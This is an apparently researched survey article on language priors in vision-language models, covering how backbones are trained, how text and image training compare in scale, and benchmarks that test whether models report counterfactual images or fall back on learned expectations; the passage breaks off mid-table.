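# Language priors in large vision-language models: the roles of text pretraining and visual instruction tuning

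## Vision-language models and the meaning of "language prior"

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. A user can give it a photograph and ask how many people are in a queue or what a road sign says. Developers usually build such a model by joining an image-processing network to a language model already trained on trillions of words. These models work well on most everyday pictures, but some of their answers match what is likely in text and contradict the image. Researchers call the expectation behind these answers the language prior. Experiments have only partly shown whether the training on text causes these errors, and how much the later training on images adds to or corrects them.

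### How the parts fit together

According to *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the common design for vision-language models combines a language model trained in advance, a vision encoder, and a connector between the two. The language model, or language backbone, is the core of the system. It operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors too. These vectors are not in the format the backbone uses for words, so the connector, a small network, converts them. The backbone receives the converted vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question, and writes its answer one token at a time.

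LLaVA-1.5, a research model from 2023, has about the simplest version of this design. A two-layer network connects CLIP, a vision encoder from OpenAI, to Vicuna, a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Later models refine the connection. In Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, the connector merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

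The backbone is by far the largest part. Molmo2's vision encoder has 380 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while its backbones have 4 to 8 billion. In MOSS-VL, which the OpenMOSS team describes in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), the backbone accounts for roughly 8.2 of 11.3 billion. MOSS-VL is also less typical because its visual tokens never join the text sequence, and the backbone accesses them through extra layers instead. The gates on those layers start at zero, so at the first step of training the backbone behaves exactly as it did on text alone.

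### Training, from text to images

The backbone is first pretrained on a very large body of text. At each position in the text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. The network learns grammar, facts and the usual colours of fruit this way, because each of them makes the next token easier to predict.

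Training with images keeps the same loss and adds the image as a further condition. For a question x, an image v and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives. Usually only the answer counts. In *GroundAnything* (2026), for instance, the loss on image examples covers the responses and leaves out the visual inputs and the prompts.

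The classic recipe has two stages. In the first, alignment, developers freeze the vision encoder and the backbone and train only the connector on captioned images. In the second, visual instruction tuning, they train the connector and the backbone together on images paired with instructions and model answers. The first LLaVA model, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), trained for one epoch on 595,000 captioned images and then for three epochs on 158,000 instruction examples. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added academic question-answering datasets and some conversations, and used 558,000 image-caption pairs and 665,000 tuning examples. The recipe is old for the field but still serves as a controlled baseline. For example, the experiments in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) use the same two datasets in the same order.

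Larger projects add much more training between alignment and tuning. The Qwen team runs three further pretraining stages that train every part of the model on a mixture of image data and plain text. Clark and colleagues skip the connector-only stage and train all parts of Molmo2 from the start, with a higher learning rate for the connector. Some developers finish with preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. All of these are forms of late fusion, in which developers add images only after text pretraining has ended. The alternative, early fusion, mixes text and images from or near the start of pretraining.

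Developers try to preserve what the backbone learned from text. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) trains only selected parts of the network in the first stage, with the stated aim of preserving the language model's "linguistic priors". Clark and colleagues reserve about a tenth of their training mixture for text-only examples for a similar reason. A strong language prior is part of what developers want from the backbone, which complicates any plan to remove it.

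### The difference in scale

Clark and colleagues point out that the data and training recipes of the strongest models are not public, so a comparison of text training with image training has to rely on open models. The model card in *Llama 2* (2023) gives the number of text tokens for the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, and *A Survey* (2024), a review of hardware and software design for language models, gives the computing time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the backbone of Molmo2-O-7B, a version of Molmo2. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers the backbones of Qwen3-VL and MOSS-VL. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, here Nvidia's A100 or its faster successor, the H100.

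| Model | Text pretraining of the backbone | Training after the parts are joined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 2 trillion tokens; over 184,000 A100-hours for the 7-billion-parameter version | 558,000 caption pairs and 665,000 tuning examples; about 208 A100-hours | almost 900 to 1 in GPU-hours |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | over 35 trillion tokens | about 2.2 trillion tokens in pretraining stages, partly plain text | about 16 to 1 in tokens |
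| Molmo2-O-7B (2026) | about 6.1 trillion tokens; about 220,000 H100-hours | about 9.3 million fine-tuning examples; about 11,600 H100-hours | about 19 to 1 in GPU-hours |
| MOSS-VL (2026) | over 35 trillion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens, partly plain text | about 25 to 1 in tokens |

The figure of 208 GPU-hours for Liu and colleagues comes from training on eight GPUs for about 6 hours on captions and 20 hours on instructions. The Olmo figure is an estimate, calculated by dividing the total tokens in all three pretraining stages by the reported speed of 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, although the last stage probably ran slower because its documents were longer.

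The ratio of text training to fine-tuning depends heavily on the unit. Molmo2's two fine-tuning stages used at most about 72 billion tokens, based on the number of steps, the batch size and the maximum sequence length. Text training used 6.1 trillion tokens, so the ratio is more than 80 to 1 in tokens but 19 to 1 in GPU-hours. The ratios differ because much of Molmo2's fine-tuning compute goes into running the vision encoder over video frames.

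Token counts can also overstate the amount of visual training. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) reports a total of 1.4 trillion tokens of multimodal pretraining, including image tokens, but only the text tokens carry supervision. On the other hand, none of the figures include the vision encoder's earlier training, which was substantial. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs.

Even allowing for all this, training data in every documented case still contains more text than multimodal data, though the gap is much smaller than it was. If each LLaVA-1.5 example took 1,000 tokens, including the image, all of its visual training used about 1.2 billion tokens, and the ratio of text to multimodal tokens was well over 1,000 to 1. For Qwen3-VL, the ratio is about 16 to 1.

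### What the prior is, and when it is too strong

*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a model that might answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a green banana in a picture. Green bananas are common in photographs, so a current model may well answer correctly. Researchers therefore test with counterfactual images, which are made to contradict common knowledge.

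A model's language prior is the answer it favours, or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, based on text and learned knowledge before it takes the image into account. Researchers usually estimate it by withholding the image and measuring the text-only likelihood of an answer, π(y|x), which they compare with π(y|x,v), the probability of the same answer with the image present. A prior override occurs when the model gives the answer its prior supports even though the image shows otherwise.

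Long and colleagues use the term a little differently, formally defining the language prior as the model's *reliance* on textual patterns, which makes a strong prior a fault by definition. It seems better to separate the expectation from the reliance, because a model can assign "yellow" a high probability when given only text about a banana and still correctly report a green one in an image. The text-only likelihood also reflects everything the model has learned before measurement, including from captions and visual instructions, so a high π("yellow"|x) in a finished model does not by itself show that text pretraining caused it.

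How much reliance is too much? Bayes' rule gives a standard. Suppose that 99 bananas are yellow for every one that is green. The prior odds are then 99 to 1 for yellow, and the image changes them as follows:

odds of green to yellow, given the image = prior odds of green to yellow × P(image | green) / P(image | yellow)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. In a black-and-white photograph it may be close to 1, so "yellow" is the right answer, at 99 per cent. If the fruit looks greenish in a dim snapshot, and a green banana would produce such a picture 20 times as often as a yellow one, the odds are still 99 to 20 in favour of yellow, or about 83 per cent. A model that answers "yellow" here is using the evidence correctly, even if this banana turns out to be green.

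Green becomes more likely than yellow once the likelihood ratio in its favor exceeds 99. A sharp picture taken in daylight might give a ratio of 10,000, which makes the odds about 101 to 1 for green. A model that answers "yellow" to that picture is relying too much on the prior.

A model can make this error even when it uses the image. Suppose it gives visual evidence 40 per cent of its proper weight on a logarithmic scale. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 then counts as 10,000 to the power of 0.4, or about 40, which leaves the odds at roughly 2.5 to 1 in favour of yellow. The image lowers the probability of "yellow" from 99 per cent to 71 per cent, but the model's answer is still wrong.

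Reversing this arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a real model. Dividing the odds with the image by the odds without it shows roughly how much weight the image received. The estimate is rough because a question about a missing picture is unusual input, and the model's response to it may differ from the expectation that influences its answer when an image is present.

A prior can also be wrong for the setting. Odds of 99 to 1 may suit pictures taken in kitchens but be badly off in a packing house that receives its fruit green. A model that uses the kitchen odds there will make too many errors on unclear pictures, even if it weighs the evidence in each picture well.

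### Errors that look the same

When a model calls a green banana "yellow", the fault may lie with a language prior, or with a vision encoder or connector that lost the difference between the two colours. If the difference was lost, the evidence that reaches the backbone has a likelihood ratio near 1, and the backbone can do no better than fall back on its prior. *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, cites work that traces some failures of vision-language models to weaknesses in CLIP. A control question helps to separate the two causes. If the model correctly names the colour of a green cup in the same light, its perception of green is probably good enough, and its expectations about bananas are the more likely cause.

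The prompt can also mislead the model. If a user asks "Why is this yellow banana so soft?" about a banana that is not yellow, a model that accepts the colour is following the user. It might accept "purple" just as readily, although nothing it has learned favours that colour. Because the false premise is part of x, it also raises the text-only likelihood of the wrong answer, so a test for learned priors needs neutral questions.

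The hardest case to separate is one in which the image itself triggers the expectation. For example, a model might be shown a picture of a bird with three legs and asked, "How many legs does this animal have?" Without the image, it would probably favour "four", since the question mentions only an animal. With the image, it recognises a bird and answers "two". The wrong answer comes from learned knowledge, but recognising the bird triggered it, so the text-only likelihood does not predict the error. If the question named the bird, an experimenter could measure the expectation from the text alone. Many published examples of "language prior" errors are of this mixed kind, and the knowledge behind them could come from captioned images as easily as from text.

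### An older problem and an untested premise

Systems were guessing answers from the question before large language models existed. In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017), Goyal and colleagues found that in the leading dataset for visual question answering, "tennis" was correct for 41 per cent of the questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" for 39 per cent of those beginning "How many". A system could therefore score well while making little use of the picture. To counter this, they collected a second, similar image with a different answer for each question. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, was later included in the tuning mixture of LLaVA-1.5. A year after the 2017 paper, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data so that the common answers in training were no longer the common ones in the test, and the accuracy of existing systems dropped sharply. These systems had learned to guess from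 the question-answer pairs in their own training sets, since none had a backbone trained on trillions of words.

Long and colleagues offer a different explanation for current models. They write that the backbone's pretraining far exceeds the rest of the training in the quantity and diversity of its data and in computing budget, and that this makes models prone to over-reliance on memorised textual patterns. The figures on scale support the claim about pretraining, but the paper assumes the causal link to over-reliance and does not test it. Long and colleagues study the internal layers of ten finished models, with and without the image; they do not compare versions of a model trained on more or less text. Zheng and colleagues also name dominant language backbones as a cause and present a case study in support. Because they blank out or remove inputs to finished models, their study can show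 how much a model gets from the text of a question, but not that the size of the text corpus is the reason.

The premise is plausible. More text should strengthen a model's expectations about bananas, and a short period of tuning may do little to weaken them. But text pretraining also teaches a model to let context override an expectation. After "The banana was far from ripe, and its skin was still", a competent language model predicts "green", and more text may well improve that skill too. The fall in the ratio of text to multimodal tokens between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL can't settle the question, because the encoders, data and model sizes changed over the same two years. A proper test needs models that differ only in the amount or order of their text training.

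## Tests for reliance on language priors

Researchers need to measure reliance on language priors before they can trace it to a stage of training. They use three kinds of test, which withhold the image, change the wording of the question while keeping the image fixed, or use counterfactual images. A model can fail any of these tests for reasons that have little to do with language priors, so failure alone does not show that the model relies on them.

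### Withholding the image

The simplest test is to ask about an image without supplying it. If the model still answers correctly, the wording of the question and general knowledge were enough to answer it. The result is mainly evidence about the question, since the same model may still use the image when it has one.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Phi-4 Multimodal, with and without images. The test used 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks, plus four new questions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about each image. With the images, the models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the original questions correctly. Without them, they answered only 5 to 9 per cent of the original questions correctly, and a similarly low share of the new ones.

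Singla and colleagues treat this as their central measure of reliance on text, but the result supports nearly the opposite conclusion, because these questions need the image and the models get most of their correct answers from it. A language prior may still cause some of the remaining errors when the image is present, but accuracy figures can't show this because they don't record which wrong answer a model gave.

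Comparing the answers themselves is more useful. If a model gives the same wrong answer with and without the image, a prior is a likely cause, although the model may have fallen back on it because the picture was unclear. The comparison also misses any expectation that the image itself triggers. A text-only condition can also be hard to create. In *VLind-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried replacing the picture with a plain block of colour or an image of the written prompt. Neither worked, and some proprietary models returned error messages.

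### Rewording the question

In Singla and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini wrote four new questions about the same image, using different amounts of existing text. It wrote one by making the original question harder, two from simpler questions about what the image shows, and the fourth from the image alone. Because the image stays the same, any difference in accuracy has to come from the question.

All eleven models in the study did worse on the new questions than on the originals, and worst on those that Gemini wrote from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3 to 35.9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64.6 to 31.6, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8 to 10.0. Singla and colleagues report that open models fall furthest, to between 10 and 16 per cent. But that range leaves out Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 42.0 per cent, the highest of any model.

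The models may have done worse because they lost help that the original wording gave them, but the new questions may also just be harder. Claude rated the difficulty of the originals at about 2.5 on a five-point scale and that of the image-only questions at 4.07. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8 per cent of Gemini's reference answers to the image-only questions, compared with 12 to 22 per cent for the other new questions. Gemini had the image when it wrote those answers, so fine detail or ambiguity probably explains many of the other models' errors as well. Attributing the drop to a language prior would require a rewording test that holds difficulty constant and specifies in advance which wrong answer the prior predicts.

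Singla and colleagues also tried to reduce the reliance by training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model produces several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. They rewarded correct, properly formatted answers and kept the vision encoder frozen. On 100 held-out images, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points, depending on the type of question. On questions from sources outside the training set, the best version's accuracy rose from 40.9 to 58.4 per cent.

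The training clearly made the model better at visual questions, but it is uncertain whether the model now relies less on priors. Better reasoning would produce the same gains, and the reward did not specifically target questions that a model relying on priors would get wrong. Singla and colleagues concede that formatting may explain part of the improvement on the held-out images, so they put more weight on the questions from new sources.

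### Counterfactual images and their controls

For a counterfactual image, the prior predicts a specific wrong answer, such as "two" for the number of legs on a three-legged bird, so the test can separate that answer from other errors. But a model might also answer "two" because it cannot make out the third leg, or because it tends to avoid contradicting common sense in any form. And a correct answer does not show that a model overcame a prior if the model does not know how many legs birds usually have.

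Lee and colleagues built VLind-Bench to separate these possibilities. Each item consists of four tests, and in each test the model has to judge one true and one false statement. One of their items concerns the Statue of Liberty:

| Test | What the model receives | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | A normal picture of the statue, and an instruction to use common sense | The statue is holding a torch | The statue is holding a sword |
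| Visual perception | A picture of the statue with a sword | The statue is in the image | An umbrella is in the image |
| Commonsense bias | The sword picture, a sentence describing the sword, and an instruction to forget common sense | The statue is holding a sword | The statue is holding a torch |
| Language prior | The sword picture and the same instruction, without the sentence | The statue is holding a sword | The statue is holding a torch |

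A model passes a test only if it judges both statements correctly. It must pass the knowledge test to take the commonsense-bias test, and all three other tests to take the language-prior test. The final score is the percentage of items reaching the language-prior test that the model passes. The commonsense-bias and language-prior tests differ mainly in that only the first includes a sentence describing the sword. If a model accepts the sword with that sentence but rejects it with the picture alone, a general reluctance to contradict common sense cannot explain the rejection.

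The filtering changes the results considerably. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B, both from 2023, each passed about 21 per cent of all language-prior tests. On the items for which they had qualified, LLaVA scored 42.0 per cent and InstructBLIP 14.6 per cent. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 7B passed none of the knowledge or perception tests, so its zero on the language-prior test does not show whether it relies on language priors.

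However, the perception test doesn't always check the detail that matters. In the Statue of Liberty example, it checks whether the model recognises the statue, but the answer depends on the sword. A model that can't make out the sword would pass the perception test, read about the sword in the third test, and then fail the fourth because of poor perception. The results by topic suggest that this matters. Weight is hard to show in a picture, and OmniLMM 12B scored zero on items about weight, compared with 81.4 per cent overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.0 per cent on those items, compared with 89.8 per cent overall.

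These scores date from 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o scored highest at 89.8 per cent, Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 79.0, and two large versions of LLaVA-NeXT scored about 60. Models with larger backbones tended to rely less on priors, which is still relevant to the question of what causes the reliance. InstructBLIP's score rose from 14.6 to 57.8 per cent when its backbone grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues could not explain the trend, but suggested that larger models overfit less during visual instruction tuning and so keep more of their ability to use the image. A larger backbone is not the same as more pretraining text, but the pattern fits poorly with the simple view that a stronger language model relies more on priors.

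*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes ViLP, a benchmark with a simpler control. Each question comes with three images, each with a different answer. A model can predict one of the answers from the text alone, but it needs the images for the other two. A model that relied only on the question would give the same answer all three times and be right once. People achieved almost perfect accuracy, while GPT-4o scored 66.17 per cent, though that figure is now out of date. The paper also proposes Image-DPO, a training method intended to make models depend more on the image.

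Keeping the question fixed rules out wording as the reason a model does better on one image than on another. But the two unusual images are also synthetic and unlike typical training data, so a model could do worse on them because they are harder to interpret.

### VLMBias: familiar things with one detail changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, objected that earlier benchmarks, including VLind-Bench, often put a biased statement into the prompt, so a model might be following the prompt. Their own benchmark, VLMBias, used neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and changed only the picture. They tested five of the best models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

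On 66 unmodified images, all five models scored 100 per cent at identifying the subject and counting the relevant parts. On the main test of 1,392 images, their mean accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and the best model, o4-mini, reached 20.25 per cent. Across the models, 75.70 per cent of answers matched the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had specified in advance. The models did little better on yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about a five-legged animal, answering 25.11 per cent correctly.

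| Subject | Change to the picture | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 |
| Game boards | A row or column more or less | 2.26 |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of rings, stripes or other parts | 6.13 |
| National flags | A star or stripe more or less | 9.25 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25 |
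| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.87 |

The illusions raise the average because they have yes-or-no answers and half of them are unaltered, so the well-known answer is correct. Accuracy on the altered half was 23.74 per cent. The mean over the other six subjects is about 11 per cent.

The models' 100 per cent score on unmodified images shows that they knew the subjects, but not that they could count the parts. A model can correctly answer "four legs" for an ordinary puma by recalling a fact. The wrong answer expected from a prior is also usually one away from the correct count. A model that overlooks one of five legs will therefore answer "four", as would a model relying on the prior.

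Overlooking a part cannot explain all of the errors. Some chessboards and flags have a part missing, so a model that gives the usual number counts too many. Vo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal vectors, on the output of vision encoders. It identified the number of legs with 95.26 per cent accuracy. The weights of the five main models are not public, so the encoders must have come from other models, but the result makes it unlikely that the extra legs are generally invisible to this kind of system.

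The prior may not always come from language. The patterned grids are new, so no text could have taught a model what their cells contain. In some grids, the number of circles in each cell rises towards the centre, but one cell breaks the pattern. Yet 43.45 per cent of answers about the grids followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. The models were continuing a pattern in the image itself, and something similar may contribute to errors on flags and game boards.

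Vo and colleagues then tested what triggers the expected answer by printing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" above a four-stripe logo. Accuracy dropped by a further 2 to 6 points. They take this as confirmation that the bias comes from the text corpus. A written name does seem to strengthen the expectation, but a model could also have learned to associate "Adidas" with three stripes from captioned photographs.

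Removing the background had a much larger effect. Vo and colleagues cut the target object out of photographs, and removed or changed the surroundings in the diagrams. Accuracy rose from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent, and the share of answers matching the expected wrong one fell from 75.70 to 35.12 per cent. This change shows that the models were not ignoring the images. They probably used the surroundings to recognise a familiar subject, which triggered the expected count. Accuracy rose by only about half as many percentage points as the share of expected answers fell, so many answers that no longer followed the prior were still wrong. This points to a weakness in counting as well.

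On the questions for which Vo and colleagues compared reasoning length, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined, while the share of expected answers kept falling. Longer reasoning may not have caused these changes, since models may reason longer about harder pictures. The o3 model used no reasoning tokens on 36.1 per cent of the questions. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on fewer than a third of the questions, and its accuracy increased by only 1.9 points. Instructions to double-check the answer or rely only on the image made little difference.

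Under time limits, people scored from about 45 to 96 per cent on this test. Two models trained to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02 per cent and gave the expected wrong answer less than half as often as the five main models. Unlike in VLind-Bench, the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the smaller ones, so the two benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether larger models rely more on their priors.

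### Results on newer models

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PriVE-Bench, which extends this kind of test beyond counting. The benchmark pairs 722 original images with 1,469 altered ones. The altered images include objects with missing parts, changed logos and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI image. Sun and colleagues classify each answer as correct, prior-following or other.

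| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) | Prior-following answers on altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 68.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 |
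| Gemma 3 12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 |

The errors are not random, and counting was again the weakest area, with an average of 77.9 per cent of answers following the prior. But the prompts in the main test state the usual fact before asking the question, so the answers reflect what the user has just said as well as what the model has learned. The figures therefore probably overstate how often the models would follow a prior when asked a neutral question. The models also made errors on 16 to 39 per cent of the originals, where the prior and the image agree.

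Sun and colleagues also tried making the evidence easier to see. Showing the original and altered images together improved accuracy for seven of the eight models, by up to 11.4 points, but lowered it by 8 points for Gemma 3 12B. Zooming in raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and cropping raised GPT-5's by 4.5. Zooming and cropping did little for the open models or made them worse. Because the researchers had already centered these views on the relevant part of the image, the remaining errors can't be explained by models failing to find it.

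More recent models do much better on the VLMBias questions. In November 2026, *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 128 of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 74.7 per cent, Claude Haiku 5.5 62.8 and GPT-6 Luna 50.8. Among other open models, Gemma 4 31B scored 45.8 per cent, Qwen3.6-27B 41.9 and Qwen3.5-9B 36.5.

These scores are not directly comparable with the original 17.05 per cent, because the subset may have a different mix of subjects. Comparisons within the subset are more reliable. Qwen improved on it by almost 33 points between two versions of the same size, so a larger model was not needed to remove many of the earlier failures. The reason for the improvement is unknown, but VLMBias had been public for more than a year, so developers may have trained on similar pictures.

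### Unable to see, or overruled

Zhang and colleagues' study is also useful because it separates two causes of error in individual cases. In their method, a model proposes aids for itself, and the researchers write the effect of the successful ones into its weights. One aid was a finer view, which divides the image into smaller patches. The other was a counting procedure that tells the model to trust what it observes over the typical value. They applied the two changes to Qwen3.8-27B separately and together, and counted how many runs gave the right answer:

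| VLMBias question | Original model | Finer view only | Counting procedure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi logo with five rings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 |
| Adidas shoe with four stripes | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Bird | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Wolf | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 |

The wolf error looks like a perception error, because only the finer view helped. With the Audi logo, the prior seems to have overridden the image. The finer view raised the number of visual tokens on the logo from 21 to 84, and the model still answered "four" every time. In its written reasoning, the original model first identified the brand and then counted "1, 2, 3, 4". Someone who saw only the final answers would attribute both errors to reliance on a prior.

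Zhang and colleagues chose these cases mainly from questions that the original model got wrong and the edited model got right, so the cases don't show how common each cause is. The counting procedure may also push the model away from the typical answer regardless of what the picture shows. In one run, the edited model traced the Audi rings one by one and counted six. Testing the edited model on ordinary four-ring logos would show whether the procedure improves counting or replaces one bias with another.

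Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the same distinction on a larger scale, with ordinary images as a control, in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They used in-context learning, which means placing worked examples (here, images with questions and correct answers) in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. They reasoned that a few examples are unlikely to teach a model to see something it could not see before, so if the examples correct an error, the model probably had the visual ability already.

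They describe the model's answer as a mixture of different routes. With two routes, recalling the usual fact and inspecting the image, the formula is

P(answer) = P(recall) × P(answer | recall) + P(inspect) × P(answer | inspect)

Examples can shift weight from recall to inspection. Suppose that inspection gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and that its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.6. On counterfactual images, where recall is always wrong, accuracy rises from 27 to 54 per cent. On ordinary images, where recall is always right, it falls from 97 to 94 per cent. If the examples had only taught the model the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image.

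The study covers animal legs, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction objects face and the spatial relation between them. Wang and colleagues balanced the answers in the examples so that a model could not improve its score by copying the most frequent one, and they mixed ordinary and counterfactual images where possible. With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved by 27.2 points on counterfactual images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Models of roughly 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved, by 11.5 to 30.3 points on the two kinds of image combined.

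A second experiment supports this interpretation. The team identified the visual tokens that carried the subject's identity, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model was answering. Without any examples, this raised the counting accuracy of Gemma 4 31B from 40.9 to 58.8 per cent. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens was less effective. This result, like the removal of backgrounds in VLMBias, suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the error.

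The examples may instead have corrected an expectation that was wrong for this test, without changing how much weight the model gives to the image. A prompt full of five-legged dogs is evidence that unusual animals are common in the test, so a model that uses Bayes' rule should lower its prior odds for the normal number of legs. Under either explanation, the visual information had to be available, because a model that relied less on its prior but couldn't detect the legs would have become much worse on ordinary pictures.

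For counting, this happened to some extent. The largest Qwen3-VL model gained 29.4 points on counterfactual animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. The mixture formula predicts this loss when inspection is unreliable, because an uncertain count replaces a correct recalled answer. The gains were also smaller for animals with four or five visible legs than for those with fewer. To isolate the problem, Wang and colleagues used 450 pictures, each with 8 to 16 simple shapes and no familiar subject. Examples did not reliably help on these pictures, and for some numbers, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower than without examples.

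A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to detect the relevant detail or may just make poor use of examples. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL improved less, and shuffling the answers in their examples had little effect, so they were barely using the content. Vo and colleagues found that counterfactual examples did not help on VLMBias, and some reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, four examples lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on the VLMBias subset from 74.7 to 68.0 per cent. Its scores also fell on the four other benchmarks that supplied the development questions, which suggests that the longer prompt or poorly chosen examples hurt performance generally. The evidence that models can detect what they fail to report is therefore good for large models and small counts, but much weaker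 elsewhere.

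## What a model learns about the visible world from text alone

A model that says a three-legged bird has two legs has learned how many legs birds usually have. Its language backbone may have learned this before any training on images, because text contains a lot of information about how things look. But text is an unreliable record of appearances, since people rarely write down what everyone can see.

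### From word frequencies to expectations

Next-token prediction has no separate procedure for learning facts about appearance. Colours, counts and shapes enter the backbone as differences in how likely one word is after others. For a given context c, the average loss is

average loss = − Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c)

where p is how often the word w follows that context in the training text, q is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all words. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so training pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text. After "a spider has eight", "legs" becomes very likely. Passages about tennis mention rackets, balls and courts together, so a racket in the context raises the probability of a ball. In the same way, the model learns how people write about bananas, which is not quite the same as learning what colour bananas are.

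Researchers call the mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it occurs reporting bias. People tend to give only as much information as a listener needs, so they leave out the obvious and mention the unusual. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332 per cent more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitised books. A model that had learned only from those two counts would put the odds of a banana being green rather than yellow at about 4.3 to 1. Reporting bias probably distorts counts of body parts too, since writers have a reason to mention that a dog has three legs but hardly ever that it has four.

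To measure the distortion, Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven basic colours. Some objects, such as carrots, usually have one colour, while others, such as cars, can have almost any. In the books, a colour word came directly before the name of a one-colour object 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.3 per cent for objects of any colour. The team then tested 14 text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. For one-colour objects, the models' colour probabilities had an average correlation of 0.63 with the phrase counts and only 0.40 with the human ratings. The best model named the typical colour for 42.9 per cent of these objects, about as well as looking up the most frequent phrase.

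Paik and colleagues concluded that text-only training is inherently limited. For colour, larger models soon overturned that conclusion. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, put the same objects to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, with five worked examples in the prompt. These are the results for one-colour objects (the GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates):

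| Model | Parameters | Typical colour correct (%) | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 19.7 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 32.3 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 53.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 82.3 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
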